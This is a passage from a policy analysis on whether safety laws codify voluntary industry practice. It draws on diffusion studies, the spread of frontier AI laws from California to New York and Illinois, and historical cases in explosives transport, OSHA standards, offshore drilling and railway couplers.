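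*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) provides more direct evidence that voluntary action reduces demand for a law. In its experiments, hearing about fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, environmental activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. In an earlier version of the study (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017), it appeared only when nearly all companies did.

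Holdouts therefore make pre-emption harder, which matters for AI because not every Seoul signatory published a framework. Voluntary frameworks did not prevent laws in California, New York or Illinois, though they may have made legislators content with milder ones. The experiments lend some support to the worry in 2023 that voluntary policies would weaken the case for regulation, but they concerned environmental programmes and measured opinions rather than votes in a legislature.

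### Voluntary action that follows enforcement

So far the law has either followed voluntary practice or influenced it only as a threat. Pedersen (2000), in *Industrial Responses to Constrained OSHA Regulation*, examined what happened to voluntary effort once a regulator was inspecting and fining firms. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, began enforcement in 1972. Pedersen worked for a federal research institute but did the study independently.

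He compared two government surveys of workplaces, from 1972–74 and 1981–83, each covering about 4,500 sites. He measured self-regulation by the change in the share of plants that employed or consulted safety and health specialists. He then checked whether this share had risen more in the manufacturing industries where OSHA had been most active between 1972 and 1979.

Pedersen found that among plants with fewer than 200 workers, hiring of safety professionals rose with all five of his measures of enforcement, including inspections, citations and fines (correlations of 0.52 to 0.60). Among larger plants, it rose only with citations for serious violations and the size of proposed fines (0.67 and 0.69). Pedersen suggests that minor penalties mean little to a large firm. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million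 threshold.

The figures are weaker than they look. They compare only 17 industries for small plants and 10 for large ones, and Pedersen could not follow individual plants. His five measures of enforcement rose and fell almost together, so the five results for small plants are close to a single result. The first survey also took place after OSHA had started inspecting. And if an industry was becoming more dangerous, or more worried about accidents, that might have both attracted inspectors and led it to hire safety staff.

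Still, the timing makes it plausible that enforcement encouraged voluntary effort. When Pedersen wrote, OSHA was preparing a standard that would require employers to set up safety and health programmes, which many firms already had. On his account, the standard would have codified a practice that OSHA's inspections and fines had helped to create.

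## What studies of policy diffusion show

A legislature that wants a safety rule can copy what leading firms do or copy another government's law. Policy diffusion is the spread of a policy from one government to others. *Transnational diffusion*, a handbook chapter by the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi, defines it as a consequence of interdependence, so one government's choice must influence another's. Under this definition, two states that pass the same law because both had the same kind of accident are not an example of diffusion.

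California, New York and Illinois passed very similar frontier AI laws within ten months. If New York and Illinois mostly copied California, the three laws are closer to one decision to codify industry practice than to three independent ones.

### Measuring how a law spreads

Researchers used to explain a state's new policy either by its own traits, such as wealth and politics, or by its neighbours' choices. Looking only at neighbours can mislead, because neighbouring states often resemble each other and may act at about the same time without influencing each other. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, combined both explanations in one model using event history analysis.

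The method estimates the hazard rate, the probability that a government adopts a policy in a given year if it has not already done so. If 40 states have no lottery at the start of a year and two adopt one, the average hazard rate for that year is 5 per cent. The two adopters then leave the data, and the other 38 remain at risk of adopting one. Berry and Berry followed 48 states from 1964, when New Hampshire adopted the first of these lotteries, to 1986. They had one observation for each year a state was at risk, and about 3 per cent of the 901 observations were adoptions.

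For a state with average income, finances and membership of fundamentalist churches, their estimates for an election year reduce to:

P = Φ(−2.22 + 0.25*N*)

*N* is the number of bordering states that already have a lottery, and Φ uses the normal (bell-shaped) curve to convert the score in brackets into a probability. In the year after an election, when politicians have less to gain from a popular new policy, the first number is −3.01.

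| Neighbours with a lottery | Chance of adoption, year after an election | Chance of adoption, election year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 11.0% |
| 6 | 6.5% | 23.4% |

Berry and Berry took the steeper rise in election years as evidence that neighbours matter more to politicians who are already motivated. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because each neighbour adds the same 0.25 in every year and the curve's shape alone would make the rise steeper in election years.

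The model also does not show why neighbours matter. A state without a lottery loses money when people cross the border to buy tickets, but a neighbour's lottery also shows politicians how one works and makes adopting one easier to defend. Lutter's *The adoption of lotteries in the United States, 1964–2007* found that regional competition and social legitimacy both played a part.

### Four ways a law spreads between cities

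Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to separate these explanations. They studied when the 675 largest American cities adopted three kinds of antismoking rule between 1975 and 2000. The rules covered government buildings, restaurants and young people's access to cigarettes. Shipan and Volden tested four mechanisms:

- Learning: a city adopts a rule because it seems to have worked elsewhere. They measured this by the share of the state's population living in cities that already had the rule.
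- Competition: a city holds back because it fears losing customers to nearby cities without the rule. They compared the population of those cities with the city's own.
- Imitation: a city copies a more prominent one in order to resemble it. They checked whether the nearest larger city had the rule.
- Coercion: a higher government pushes a city towards or away from a rule. They checked whether the state had its own law, and whether that law barred cities from passing theirs.

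Shipan and Volden explain the difference between learning and imitation with two children. One avoids a hot burner after seeing somebody touch it, while the other jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did.

The study first tested each mechanism separately, then all four in one model. The table gives the change in the odds of adoption (the chance that a city adopts the rule divided by the chance that it does not). The last column converts the combined model's coefficients into the same units.

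| Change in circumstances | Tested separately | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points more of the state's population covered (learning) | +49% | +38% |
| A typical increase (one standard deviation) in uncovered neighbouring population (competition) | −33% | −26% |
| Nearest larger city has the rule (imitation) | about +200% | +58% |
| State has its own law (coercion) | −26% | −29% |
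| State law bars local rules (coercion) | −94% | −94% |

Much of what looked like imitation was therefore probably learning. Imitation also faded quickly. When Shipan and Volden used neighbours' policies from two years earlier, the coefficient for imitation fell by nearly half, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. Larger cities learned more from others and worried less about losing business.

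The estimate for learning still depends on an indirect measure, because Shipan and Volden could observe how much opportunity a city had to learn but not what its council members knew. A statewide campaign that persuaded many cities separately would produce a similar pattern. Shipan and Volden defend the measure by pointing out that cities rarely repealed these rules and that health research found them effective. That defence would be much weaker for a new kind of law whose effects nobody has measured.

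### Whether local laws speed up a state law

Cities often act before their state does. In *Bottom-Up Federalism*, Shipan and Volden (2006) asked whether this makes a state law more likely. It could, through a snowball effect, if local laws show state legislators that a policy is workable and popular. But local laws could also make a state law less likely, through a pressure valve effect, if the people who care most win in their own cities and stop pressing the state.

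Across the 50 states, local antismoking laws had no clear average effect on whether a state passed its own law. They made a state law more likely in some states and less likely in others. Where state legislators earned $70,000 a year, the annual chance of a statewide restaurant law rose from under 2 per cent with no local coverage to over 16 per cent when local laws covered half the population. Where legislators were unpaid, the same increase in coverage lowered the chance from 4 per cent to almost zero. Shipan and Volden treat pay as a sign of a professional legislature, whose members have the time and staff to study what cities have tried. The pressure valve effect, in which local laws reduce the pressure for a state law, was the stronger of the two in just over half the states.

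Neighbouring states also mattered. For a state with four neighbours, each additional neighbour with an antismoking law raised the odds of adoption by 59 per cent.

Voluntary safety frameworks could also make a law more likely by showing that a precaution is feasible, or less likely by reducing demand for one. The antismoking results suggest that the effect depends partly on whether the legislature has the capacity to build on what labs already do.

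The possibility of national action can have a similar effect. The USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?* summarises later research by McCann, Shipan and Volden. They found that national discussions made reform less likely in states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies, perhaps because legislators hoped that Congress would deal with the issue.

### Bills that business groups write

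A law can also spread because an outside group offers the same text to many legislatures. The best-known example is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings companies and conservative state legislators together to draft model bills. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez compared these bills with state legislation in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014) and found that legislators relied on ALEC more when they had little time and few staff to develop policy themselves.

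The practice extends well beyond ALEC. *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), an investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, used software to compare model bills with legislation in all 50 states. It found more than 10,000 bills over eight years that were copied almost entirely from model bills, and more than 2,100 of them became law. Companies, industry groups and political campaigners wrote the model bills.

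Matching text is good evidence of where a bill's wording came from, but not of who caused it to pass. A legislator who already wanted a policy may borrow convenient language. Text matching also misses a group's influence on bills that legislators reword. A bill from an industry group does not necessarily codify existing practice, since the group may be asking for something its members do not do yet, or for protection from rules and lawsuits.

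### Firms that apply a strict rule everywhere

Firms can spread a rule by following it where no law requires it. David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) describes a "California effect", in which a large market with strict standards leads other places to raise theirs. His main example was car emissions. Congress allowed California to set tighter limits than the rest of the country and later brought the national limits closer to California's. German carmakers, which already made cleaner cars for the American market, supported stricter rules in Europe.

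In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Anu Bradford argues that companies apply EU rules worldwide under certain conditions. The EU market must be too valuable to leave, and EU regulators must be willing and able to enforce strict rules. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to European consumers. A single worldwide standard must also be cheaper for the company than separate versions.

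The last condition often fails. For years, carmakers sold one version of some models in California and another in the other 49 states, so the stricter standard spread only where lawmakers adopted it. In 2018 Facebook moved more than 1.5 billion users outside Europe from terms with its Irish company to terms with its American one, which kept them outside the EU's new privacy law. In 2024 Apple opened iPhones to rival app stores to comply with another EU law, but only in the EU. These cases show that a large market is not enough, which is consistent with Bradford's argument that the effect is conditional.

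Frontier AI partly meets the condition. A developer typically trains one model for many markets and writes one safety framework, so a separate framework for each state would make little sense. But the developer could more easily delay a release or offer fewer features in one place.

Bradford also describes a second stage, in which companies that already follow the EU's rules press other governments to adopt them so that domestic competitors bear the same costs. The resulting law would appear to codify voluntary practice, even though companies adopted the practice to comply with a law elsewhere. The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, a month before California enacted SB 53. They could not have led to Anthropic's 2023 policy, which came before the AI Act was final, but they may have made SB 53 easier for companies to accept.

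### What firms did before the law

Most diffusion studies record when governments acted but not what firms were doing beforehand. In Shipan and Volden's data, a city that restricted smoking in restaurants counts as an adopter whether all its restaurants already had non-smoking sections or none did. Shipan and Volden controlled for the state's adult smoking rate, but that does not measure what restaurants did.

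The omission could also distort the estimates. Suppose a restaurant chain bans smoking across a region, and this makes it easy for several cities to pass smoking laws. The laws would seem to spread from city to city even if each council was responding only to its own restaurants.

The studies also do not measure how strict each law was. Shipan and Volden put total smoking bans in the same category as rules that required only a non-smoking section, because they found well over 200 variants among the state laws alone. This was reasonable for studying adoption, but their results therefore cannot show whether governments codified existing practice or went beyond it.

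A few studies measure behaviour before a law took effect. Clay and colleagues did so for school attendance, but they studied families rather than firms. Christopher Carpenter's *The Effects of Local Workplace Smoking Laws on Smoking Restrictions and Exposure to Smoke at Work* (2009) is more relevant because it uses surveys that asked Ontario workers about smoking restrictions at their own workplaces. Like the school attendance laws, the smoking laws mainly affected those who were not already doing what the law required. Conditions changed mostly for blue-collar workers, whose employers had been more likely to allow smoking.

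Carpenter studied what the laws changed, not why cities passed them. To find out how often safety law follows practice, researchers would need an event history study that also tracked the share of firms already taking the precaution each year. They could then test whether a law becomes more likely as that share rises, and compare this effect with the effect of neighbours' laws.

### How California's text reached New York and Illinois

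Only three states have adopted frontier AI laws, too few for a useful estimate of the hazard rate, but the texts of the laws are good evidence of copying. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, describes the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk as "virtually identical". Each includes harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. Legislators working separately would be unlikely to choose the same two numbers. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the first threshold at 100 people, and the state later changed it to California's 50.

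New York had developed its own bill, but California passed its law, SB 53, first. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened SB 53 before it passed. *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, by the legislation-tracking company MultiState, reports that New York aligned its bill with SB 53 a few months later. In doing so, New York also adopted the results of California's negotiations.

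*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes Illinois's law as modelled on the California and New York bills. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, its penalties follow New York's structure, while its ban on local AI regulation resembles one in California's law that New York's lacks. Illinois also added annual independent audits, which advocates had failed to get into either earlier law.

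Coercion fits worst of Shipan and Volden's four mechanisms. No higher government required these laws, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

Learning explains the spread of these laws only in a limited sense. New York enacted its law in December 2025, before California's took effect in January 2026, so it could not have learned whether California's worked. Illinois had about six months of experience to draw on, which is very little for judging laws about rare catastrophes. But both states could learn that a governor would sign such a bill and that major developers would tolerate it.

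Imitation is plausible because New York acted quickly and California is home to much of the industry. But it does not explain why Illinois added audits, or why New York, which already had its own bill, would want to resemble California.

Competition in its usual form also fits poorly, because a company cannot escape these laws by moving its offices. But Shipan and Volden also allow for the opposite case, in which governments benefit from having the same rule as their neighbours, and this describes the AI laws better. After SB 53 passed, Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that state laws could create "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" (Fortune, 2025). A state that reuses California's definitions largely answers this complaint, since developers already have to comply with them.

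Companies also pushed directly for uniform rules. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California's governor to lead in harmonising state rules with national standards. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that the company lobbied state by state, in California, New York and then Illinois. In an opinion piece in the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, OpenAI wrote that it had engaged with policymakers there "as the bill took shape".

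In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026), Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, urges states to pass laws "that mirror one another" until they amount to a national standard, a strategy he calls "reverse federalism." He names published safety frameworks, incident reporting and independent audits as the core elements, and warns against "policy creep" beyond them.

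This resembles the spread of model bills, except that OpenAI was promoting a law California had already enacted instead of a text drafted by an industry group. It also resembles Bradford's second stage, because a company that must comply in California has reason to want the same rule elsewhere. The best explanation is probably a combination of political learning, corporate lobbying and the advantages of uniformity. It is hard to establish how much the lobbying contributed. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the laws as the success of its own strategy, and legislators in New York and Illinois had their own reasons to choose a text that had already survived a governor's review.

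A law copied from another state can require more than the original, as the Illinois audits show. In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills on outside assessment of AI systems. CIO Dive reports that the first sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and the second creates a register of AI auditors. Although Illinois's governor signed first, that is not evidence that California copied Illinois, because Senator Jerry McNerney had introduced the first California bill in early 2025, more than a year before Illinois passed its law.

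## Industry standards that became law: explosives, workplaces and offshore drilling

Diffusion studies rarely record what firms did before a law passed, but histories of single industries often do. The view that safety law only codifies existing practice should be strongest where a government made an industry's own rules binding. American regulators do this routinely. A federal statute directs agencies to use technical standards from private bodies that set them by consensus to carry out policy. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates offshore drilling, incorporates 125 industry standards by reference in its rules, according to its *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026).

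Three American cases fit the codification view unusually well: the rules for carrying explosives by rail, the first federal workplace standards, and the safety management rule for offshore drilling. The table shows how each case scores on the four claims about timing, content, reach and effect.

| Claim | Explosives on railways (1908) | Workplace standards (1971) | Offshore safety management (2010) |
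|---|---|---|---|
| Timing: the rule followed the practice | True | True of the written standards | True |
| Content: it demanded no more than the leading firms did | Mostly true | True on paper, uncertain in practice | Mostly true until a 2013 revision |
| Reach: it bound few firms that were not already complying | False | Probably false | False |
| Effect: it changed little behaviour | Probably false | Uncertain | Probably false |

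### How the railways wrote the explosives rules

As common carriers, American railways had to accept freight, including dynamite, from anyone who made a reasonable request, but they could set conditions on how the shipper packed it and warned of its hazards. The federal law of 1908 codified many of the conditions that railways and shippers had worked out between them, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Hazardous Materials Transportation Regulations* (1986), a study for Congress.

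The Pennsylvania Railroad wrote some of the first systematic rules for transporting explosives. It had more explosives manufacturers along its lines than any other railway (Aldrich, 2002, *Regulating Transportation of Hazardous Substances*), and it issued a general notice on the subject in 1899. By 1905 many other railways had their own rules, most of them similar to the Pennsylvania's.

But written rules were hard to enforce, and competition made this worse. *Some Advantages of Membership in Bureau of Explosives*, a circular that the railways' own inspection body wrote after the law passed, explains that shippers objected strongly to expensive precautions if their competitors could avoid them. This put pressure on the railways' traffic departments. A railway that insisted on better packing might lose customers to a less careful line and could still receive that line's badly packed dynamite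 at a junction.

Aldrich concludes that these problems led the Pennsylvania Railroad to seek rules for the whole industry, and then the railways to seek a federal law. Anthropic's case for SB 53 was similar, since it was already taking precautions and wanted its competitors to take them too. But the railways had a more immediate reason, since a competitor's carelessness could blow up their own trains.

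The first attempt at a law was a 1904 bill, which failed. James McCrea, a Pennsylvania Railroad executive and later the company's president, helped to prepare it. One manufacturer, the Masurite Corporation, appeared to oppose it because it might expose trade secrets. In May 1905 a train ran into dynamite at Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, killing 20 people and injuring 100, according to a corrected report in the *New York Times*.

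The American Railway Association, the railways' trade body, brought in an Army ordnance officer, B. W. Dunn, and had rules ready by October. Nobody opposed them. Aldrich suggests this was probably because they were voluntary and put most of the burden on shippers. The association also created the Bureau of Explosives to inspect shipments and develop standards. The Office of Technology Assessment dates the Bureau to 1905, but the industry's own account, the Association of American Railroads' *Bureau of Explosives (BOE)*, gives 1907 and calls the Bureau a "self-policing agency".

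There was little public pressure for a law. Aldrich searched an index of popular magazines and found no interest in regulating explosives on trains, probably because they caused so few accidents. Explosives accounted for only 132 of the more than 120,000 deaths and injuries on American railways in 1907. The railways did much of the lobbying themselves, and McCrea wrote to several senators about the bill in March 1908.

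### What the 1908 law added

The U.S. Congress passed *An Act To promote the safe transportation in interstate commerce of explosives* on 30 May 1908. The Act gave the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railway regulator, 90 days to write regulations on packing, marking, loading and handling. The ICC based them on the Bureau's standards, so the claims about timing and content are largely true. But the Act also required the regulations to follow the "best known practicable means" of securing safety, which set the standard at the best available practice and allowed the ICC to raise it as knowledge improved.

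The claim about reach is false. The Bureau could bind only its members, and some railways had not joined, but the Act's regulations bound every common carrier that moved explosives by land between states. The Act also made it a crime for a shipper to mislabel a package or hide its contents from the railway's agent. Anyone who knowingly broke the law faced a fine of up to $2,000, up to 18 months in prison, or both.

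The need for industry support probably made the law narrower. The ICC could now write regulations for explosives, but not for other dangerous cargoes. Aldrich thinks the sponsors realised that including them could have provoked the whole chemical industry, which did object when the Bureau later extended its own rules to these substances.

Explosives killed few people on railroads in the years after the law. The Board of Railway Commissioners' *Explosives-related fatalities on all U.S./Canadian railroads, 1909-1921* (1927) counts six deaths in 1909, two in 1910, one in 1911, and none in the next four years. The 13-year total of 18, including two deaths from wartime sabotage, is lower than the death toll at Harrisburg alone.

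These figures begin after the law, so they cannot show how much of the improvement it caused. The Bureau was already inspecting shipments before 1908, and some of the improvement may have come without the law. A single large explosion could also have completely changed the total. The law probably changed behaviour, since it gave inspectors legal backing and bound railways outside the Bureau, but nobody can measure how much.

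The law also strengthened the Bureau, the private body whose rules it had adopted. In a circular, the Bureau told railways that the law required them to instruct their employees as well as publish the regulations. A railway outside the Bureau would have to hire its own inspector or go without special inspections, and the Bureau said that hiring one would cost more than membership.

### How long the government relied on the Bureau

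The ICC had few technical staff and still depended on the industry. In 1921 Congress formally allowed it to use the Bureau's services, and the ICC then delegated extensive rule-making and enforcement to the Bureau. Regulators later applied the railway rules to ships, lorries and aircraft. Congress used a similar method for train brakes in 1958, when it directed the ICC to adopt the railway association's rules, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones Safety*.

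This arrangement produced detailed rules, but they grew piecemeal. Each new product or container needed a special permit, and the ICC periodically turned groups of permits into regulations. In 1973 a cargo jet carrying several tons of hazardous materials crashed. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the inquiry found a general lack of compliance and attributed it to fragmented authority, complicated rules, companies' unfamiliarity with them and too little government inspection.

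Congress strengthened the government's powers in 1975, and federal officials began taking back the Bureau's authority three years later. Under a proposal in the Federal Register (1979), for example, a workshop that repaired certain gas cylinders would need approval from a federal official instead of the Bureau, but the Bureau's laboratory would continue to test explosives. The Materials Transportation Bureau's *Hazardous Materials Regulations; Withdrawal of Certain Bureau of Explosives Delegations of Authority* (1980) then cancelled most of the Bureau of Explosives' remaining powers. By then the government had relied on it for about 70 years.

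### OSHA's wholesale adoption of private standards

The workplace agency OSHA adopted private standards much faster and with far less scrutiny. The 1970 Act that created it required the Secretary of Labor to issue existing "national consensus standards" as binding rules, along with standards the federal government already applied to some employers. Private bodies such as the American National Standards Institute had written the consensus standards through a process meant to win broad agreement among those affected.

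The law strongly favoured adoption. According to OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, the Secretary had to adopt a standard unless it would not improve safety or health for particular employees. If two standards conflicted, the more protective one applied. The Secretary's power to adopt standards this way lasted for two years from 28 April 1971. *Kiewit Power Constructors* (2018), a decision by OSHRC, the commission that hears disputes over OSHA citations, explains that the Secretary could use this power without the usual public notice and comment. Congress wanted rules in place quickly, and chose standards that industries generally already knew.

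OSHA adopted more than 4,000 general industry standards in its first year, plus others for particular industries such as construction, according to Noble's *Liberalism at Work*, a history of the agency. In 1978 it revoked 982 of the general standards, nearly a quarter, because it concluded they were irrelevant to safety. Critics had ridiculed many of them as trivial. Cheit (1990) writes in *Setting Safety Standards* that OSHA damaged its reputation by adopting private standards on everything from toilet seats to stepladders and enforcing them almost indiscriminately.

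The agency could hardly have examined thousands of standards properly in a year. Private standards also serve many purposes besides preventing serious injuries. A detailed recommendation about toilet seats may seem harmless to a company that is free to ignore it, but it can become absurd when an inspector issues a citation for it.

This makes the claim about content hard to judge. The standards codified what private bodies or the government had already published, so they demanded nothing new on paper. But a published standard is weak evidence of what even the leading firms did. If a good company had ignored some of the less useful provisions, it too had to change when OSHA adopted them. The standards may therefore have required more than firms were already doing.

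The standards also reached many more employers than before. Some of the federal standards had applied only to companies with government contracts under the Walsh-Healey Act, and OSHA at first kept that Act's limit on the kinds of work they covered. In September 1971 it removed the limit, again without public comment, and applied the standards to every employer covered by the new law, including construction firms. Employers were still disputing the change decades later, as in *Kiewit Power Constructors*, a case about a requirement for facilities to wash off corrosive substances quickly.

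### Why the old standards were hard to replace

OSHA adopted standards far faster than it improved them. Once the special power expired, the agency had to use ordinary rule-making, and an average health standard took almost three years to develop. Noble counts only 15 major health rules between 1971 and 1984. Eleven of them set exposure levels, and thirteen revised limits from the original package. The 1971 limits stayed in force for most of the substances in that package.

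OSHA's speed therefore caused lasting problems. Some of its standards were too trivial to keep, some of its exposure limits may have been too weak, and the agency had to correct both through a much slower process than the one that had created them.

OSHA sometimes set rules stricter than ordinary industry practice. In 1976 it limited emissions from coke ovens, which bake coal for steelmaking, to the lowest level it considered feasible. It took that level from the most advanced coke plant in the United States, so the rule codified one plant's practice and required the rest of the industry to meet the same level.

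Standards that became law were often weakly enforced. In 1980, OSHA inspected workplaces that employed only 5 per cent of private-sector workers outside farming and mining. Over 13 years, the average penalty was $56.27 per violation. The average fine for a serious violation was $263.05 between 1973 and 1985, when the maximum was $1,000.

Pedersen found that small plants hired more safety professionals where OSHA was more active, which suggests that enforcement still had some effect. But this finding concerns OSHA's activity as a whole, so it cannot show whether adopting the private standards made workplaces safer. Many of the 982 revoked standards probably prevented few injuries even where employers obeyed them.

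### From Recommended Practice 75 to the offshore rule

The offshore case is the closest of the three to frontier AI law. The American Petroleum Institute (API), an oil industry association, wrote a technical standard called Recommended Practice 75. It describes how offshore operators should manage safety at their own installations, including by analysing hazards, writing operating procedures, maintaining equipment, and reviewing changes before making them. A law that requires such a safety programme is management-based regulation, which makes firms write and follow their own risk plans instead of prescribing every safeguard.

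Use of the practice had been voluntary for almost 20 years when it became mandatory. The government considered a broad requirement in 2006, then proposed a narrower one in June 2009. BOEMRE, the regulator at the time and a predecessor of BSEE, explains in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010) that the proposal covered four elements: hazards analysis, management of change, operating procedures and mechanical integrity.

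On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BOEMRE published its final rule on 15 October, this time incorporating every element of the API document by reference. The agency said several commenters had asked for this.

The agency was already moving to turn the voluntary practice into law before the explosion. At that time, *Safety environmental management system requirements change*, an article in the trade magazine E&P, predicted a final rule in June 2010. The disaster certainly made the rule harder to oppose. It may also have helped widen the rule from four elements to all of them, though the comments asking for a fuller version could have persuaded the agency on their own.

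Another trade publication, World Oil's *What's new in production*, described the final rule as "really just API Recommended Practice 75, with one crucial difference": operators now had to follow it. This supports the claims about timing and content, but the article also noted that compliance had varied before the rule.

Control Global's *SEMS After Deepwater Horizon* divides operators by how much work they did offshore. The 41 with moderate activity reported good compliance with the voluntary programme, but most operators with low activity, the largest group, did not have an effective one. These were the clearest holdouts, and the rule gave them little time to build a programme from scratch.

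The good results came from the operators themselves, without an independent audit, and Control Global warned that some companies may have been too optimistic. It expected even the moderate-activity operators to need considerable work to meet the new rule. It also cited a 2011 report by Michael Bromwich, then BOEMRE's director, that the share of companies meeting the voluntary requirements had been declining. If that was right, the law may have prevented some firms from falling back as well as making others catch up.

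BSEE's *SEMS Fact Sheet* also says that many larger companies already had safety management systems, but that these were limited in their effectiveness because they were voluntary. The well in the Deepwater Horizon disaster belonged to BP, one of the largest operators in the Gulf. Extending the voluntary system to small holdouts would have closed a real gap, but it would not have addressed the possibility that a leading firm would fail to follow its own plan.

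### What independent audits added

The regulator addressed that problem in a second rule, proposed in September 2011 and completed in 2013. According to BSEE, the new rule required independent third parties to carry out the audits. It also gave workers the authority to stop work that put people in imminent danger. These changes went beyond making the original API document mandatory, so they made the claim about content much weaker.

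A company can honestly report that it has procedures for reviewing changes to equipment, even if an independent auditor who examines its records finds that managers often skip the review. The audit requirement therefore moved the rule from the practices companies published towards the practices they carried out. Auditors can still miss problems, especially if the operator chooses and pays them, but misleading an auditor is harder than giving misleading answers on a questionnaire.

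BSEE has since published an analysis of the fourth cycle of audits. Repeated audits let the regulator compare compliance over time, which it could not do reliably with self-reports from the voluntary years. They are also more useful than counting disasters on the scale of Deepwater Horizon, which are too rare to show whether management has improved. The rule probably changed behaviour, because many small operators had lacked an effective programme, but a programme can pass an audit without reducing accidents.

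### Whether private standards are weaker than public ones

If industry standards are usually lax, a law that codifies them may require too little even when every firm obeys. Cheit found that many people assume the standards are lax, and examined the reasons for this assumption. Firms can refuse to help write a voluntary standard, or ignore the result. A committee that needs broad agreement may therefore weaken its standard to keep them involved. Consumers and workers are also harder to organise than companies, so they may have little influence on the committee.

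These are good reasons for suspicion, but many supposedly voluntary standards are difficult to avoid for a manufacturer that wants to sell its products. Cities write the standards of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a product-testing organisation, into their building codes. Gas utilities generally would not install an appliance without certification from the American Gas Association's laboratories, and large retailers put private standards in their purchase orders.

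Recommended Practice 75 had no such pressure behind it, judging by how many small operators went without an effective programme. The explosives rules had some, since a railway could impose conditions on shippers but risked losing them to a competitor. Frontier developers have even more freedom, because each writes its own safety framework without needing a committee's agreement.

Cheit tested the assumption by comparing public and private standards for similar hazards in grain elevators, wood stoves, gas space heaters and aircraft fire safety. Neither sector was consistently stricter. For wood stoves, UL tested whether the product was safe, while the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission mainly required manufacturers to give buyers safety information. For grain elevators, by contrast, OSHA set a specific limit on how much explosive dust could build up, and the industry fought the limit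 in court.

Four pairs are too few to establish how often private standards are stricter, and the comparisons date from the 1980s, but they are enough to refute the claim that a private standard must be weaker than a public one. By Cheit's count, UL also had more than 500 standards in force, while the Consumer Product Safety Commission had adopted about a dozen product safety standards since 1973, several of which courts had struck down. A government that refused to use private standards would have had to write far more of its own or leave many products without a public standard.

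## Laws that forced the holdouts: railway couplers and phosphorus matches

An industry can agree on a safer method and then largely fail to use it. American railways chose a standard automatic coupler in 1887, but only about a quarter of their equipment had automatic couplers when Congress made them compulsory in 1893. American match manufacturers were still using the phosphorus that was destroying their workers' jaws in 1909, although they knew of a harmless substitute. In both industries, some of the firms that had not switched wanted a law requiring every firm to switch at the same time.

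### How couplers and air brakes work

Most American freight cars of the 1880s had link-and-pin couplers. A worker stood between two cars as they came together, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped a pin through it. If he was slow, the cars could crush his hand or body. To stop the train, brakemen climbed along the roofs of the moving cars and turned a brake wheel on each one. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), a history for the federal railway regulator, reports that one trainman in nine was injured in 1893 and one in 115 died. Coupling accounted for 44 per cent of the casualties.

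Eli Janney's automatic coupler works like two hands hooking their fingers together. Each car has a hinged iron jaw, and when two cars meet, the jaws close around each other and lock. A worker can release them without stepping between the cars.

George Westinghouse's automatic air brake uses compressed air to hold the brakes off, as Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* explains. A pipe carries the air from the locomotive along the train. When the driver lets some of it out, the pressure drops and the brakes apply on every connected car. They also apply if the train breaks in two, because the air escapes.

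### Why a railway gained little by acting alone

Both devices depend on how the neighbouring cars are equipped. An automatic coupler needs a compatible coupler to lock onto, and a car without an air pipe cuts off the brakes on all the cars behind it. This mattered more once freight cars travelled widely over other companies' tracks. In 1886 most American railways adopted the same track gauge, which turned hundreds of incompatible lines into one network, according to the Federal Railroad Administration.

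Suppose a railway owns half the cars in its trains, other lines own the rest, and the cars mix at random. If the railway fits automatic couplers to all its cars and the other lines fit none, only a quarter of the couplings will join two fitted cars, and workers must still step between the cars for the rest. If the other lines have already fitted theirs, the same spending raises the share of automatic couplings from 25 to 100 per cent, three times the gain from acting first.

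A railway could avoid some of this problem by keeping its air-braked cars together. This was easiest with passenger trains, where air brakes first spread. Some freight lines also adopted them early. By 1891 the Northern Pacific had air brakes on 75 to 80 per cent of its freight cars, according to *Corporate and Business Organization*, a set of historical notes from Stanford University.

After brake trials on the Burlington railway in 1886 and 1887, the Master Car Builders' Association, a trade body, made Janney's type of coupler its standard in 1887. Railways then knew which design to buy, and a line that bought it could expect its cars to couple with those of other lines that did the same. But the association could not make anyone buy it. Six years later, about three quarters of the equipment still lacked automatic couplers. If fitted and unfitted cars had mixed at random, only about 6 per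 cent of couplings would have joined two fitted cars.

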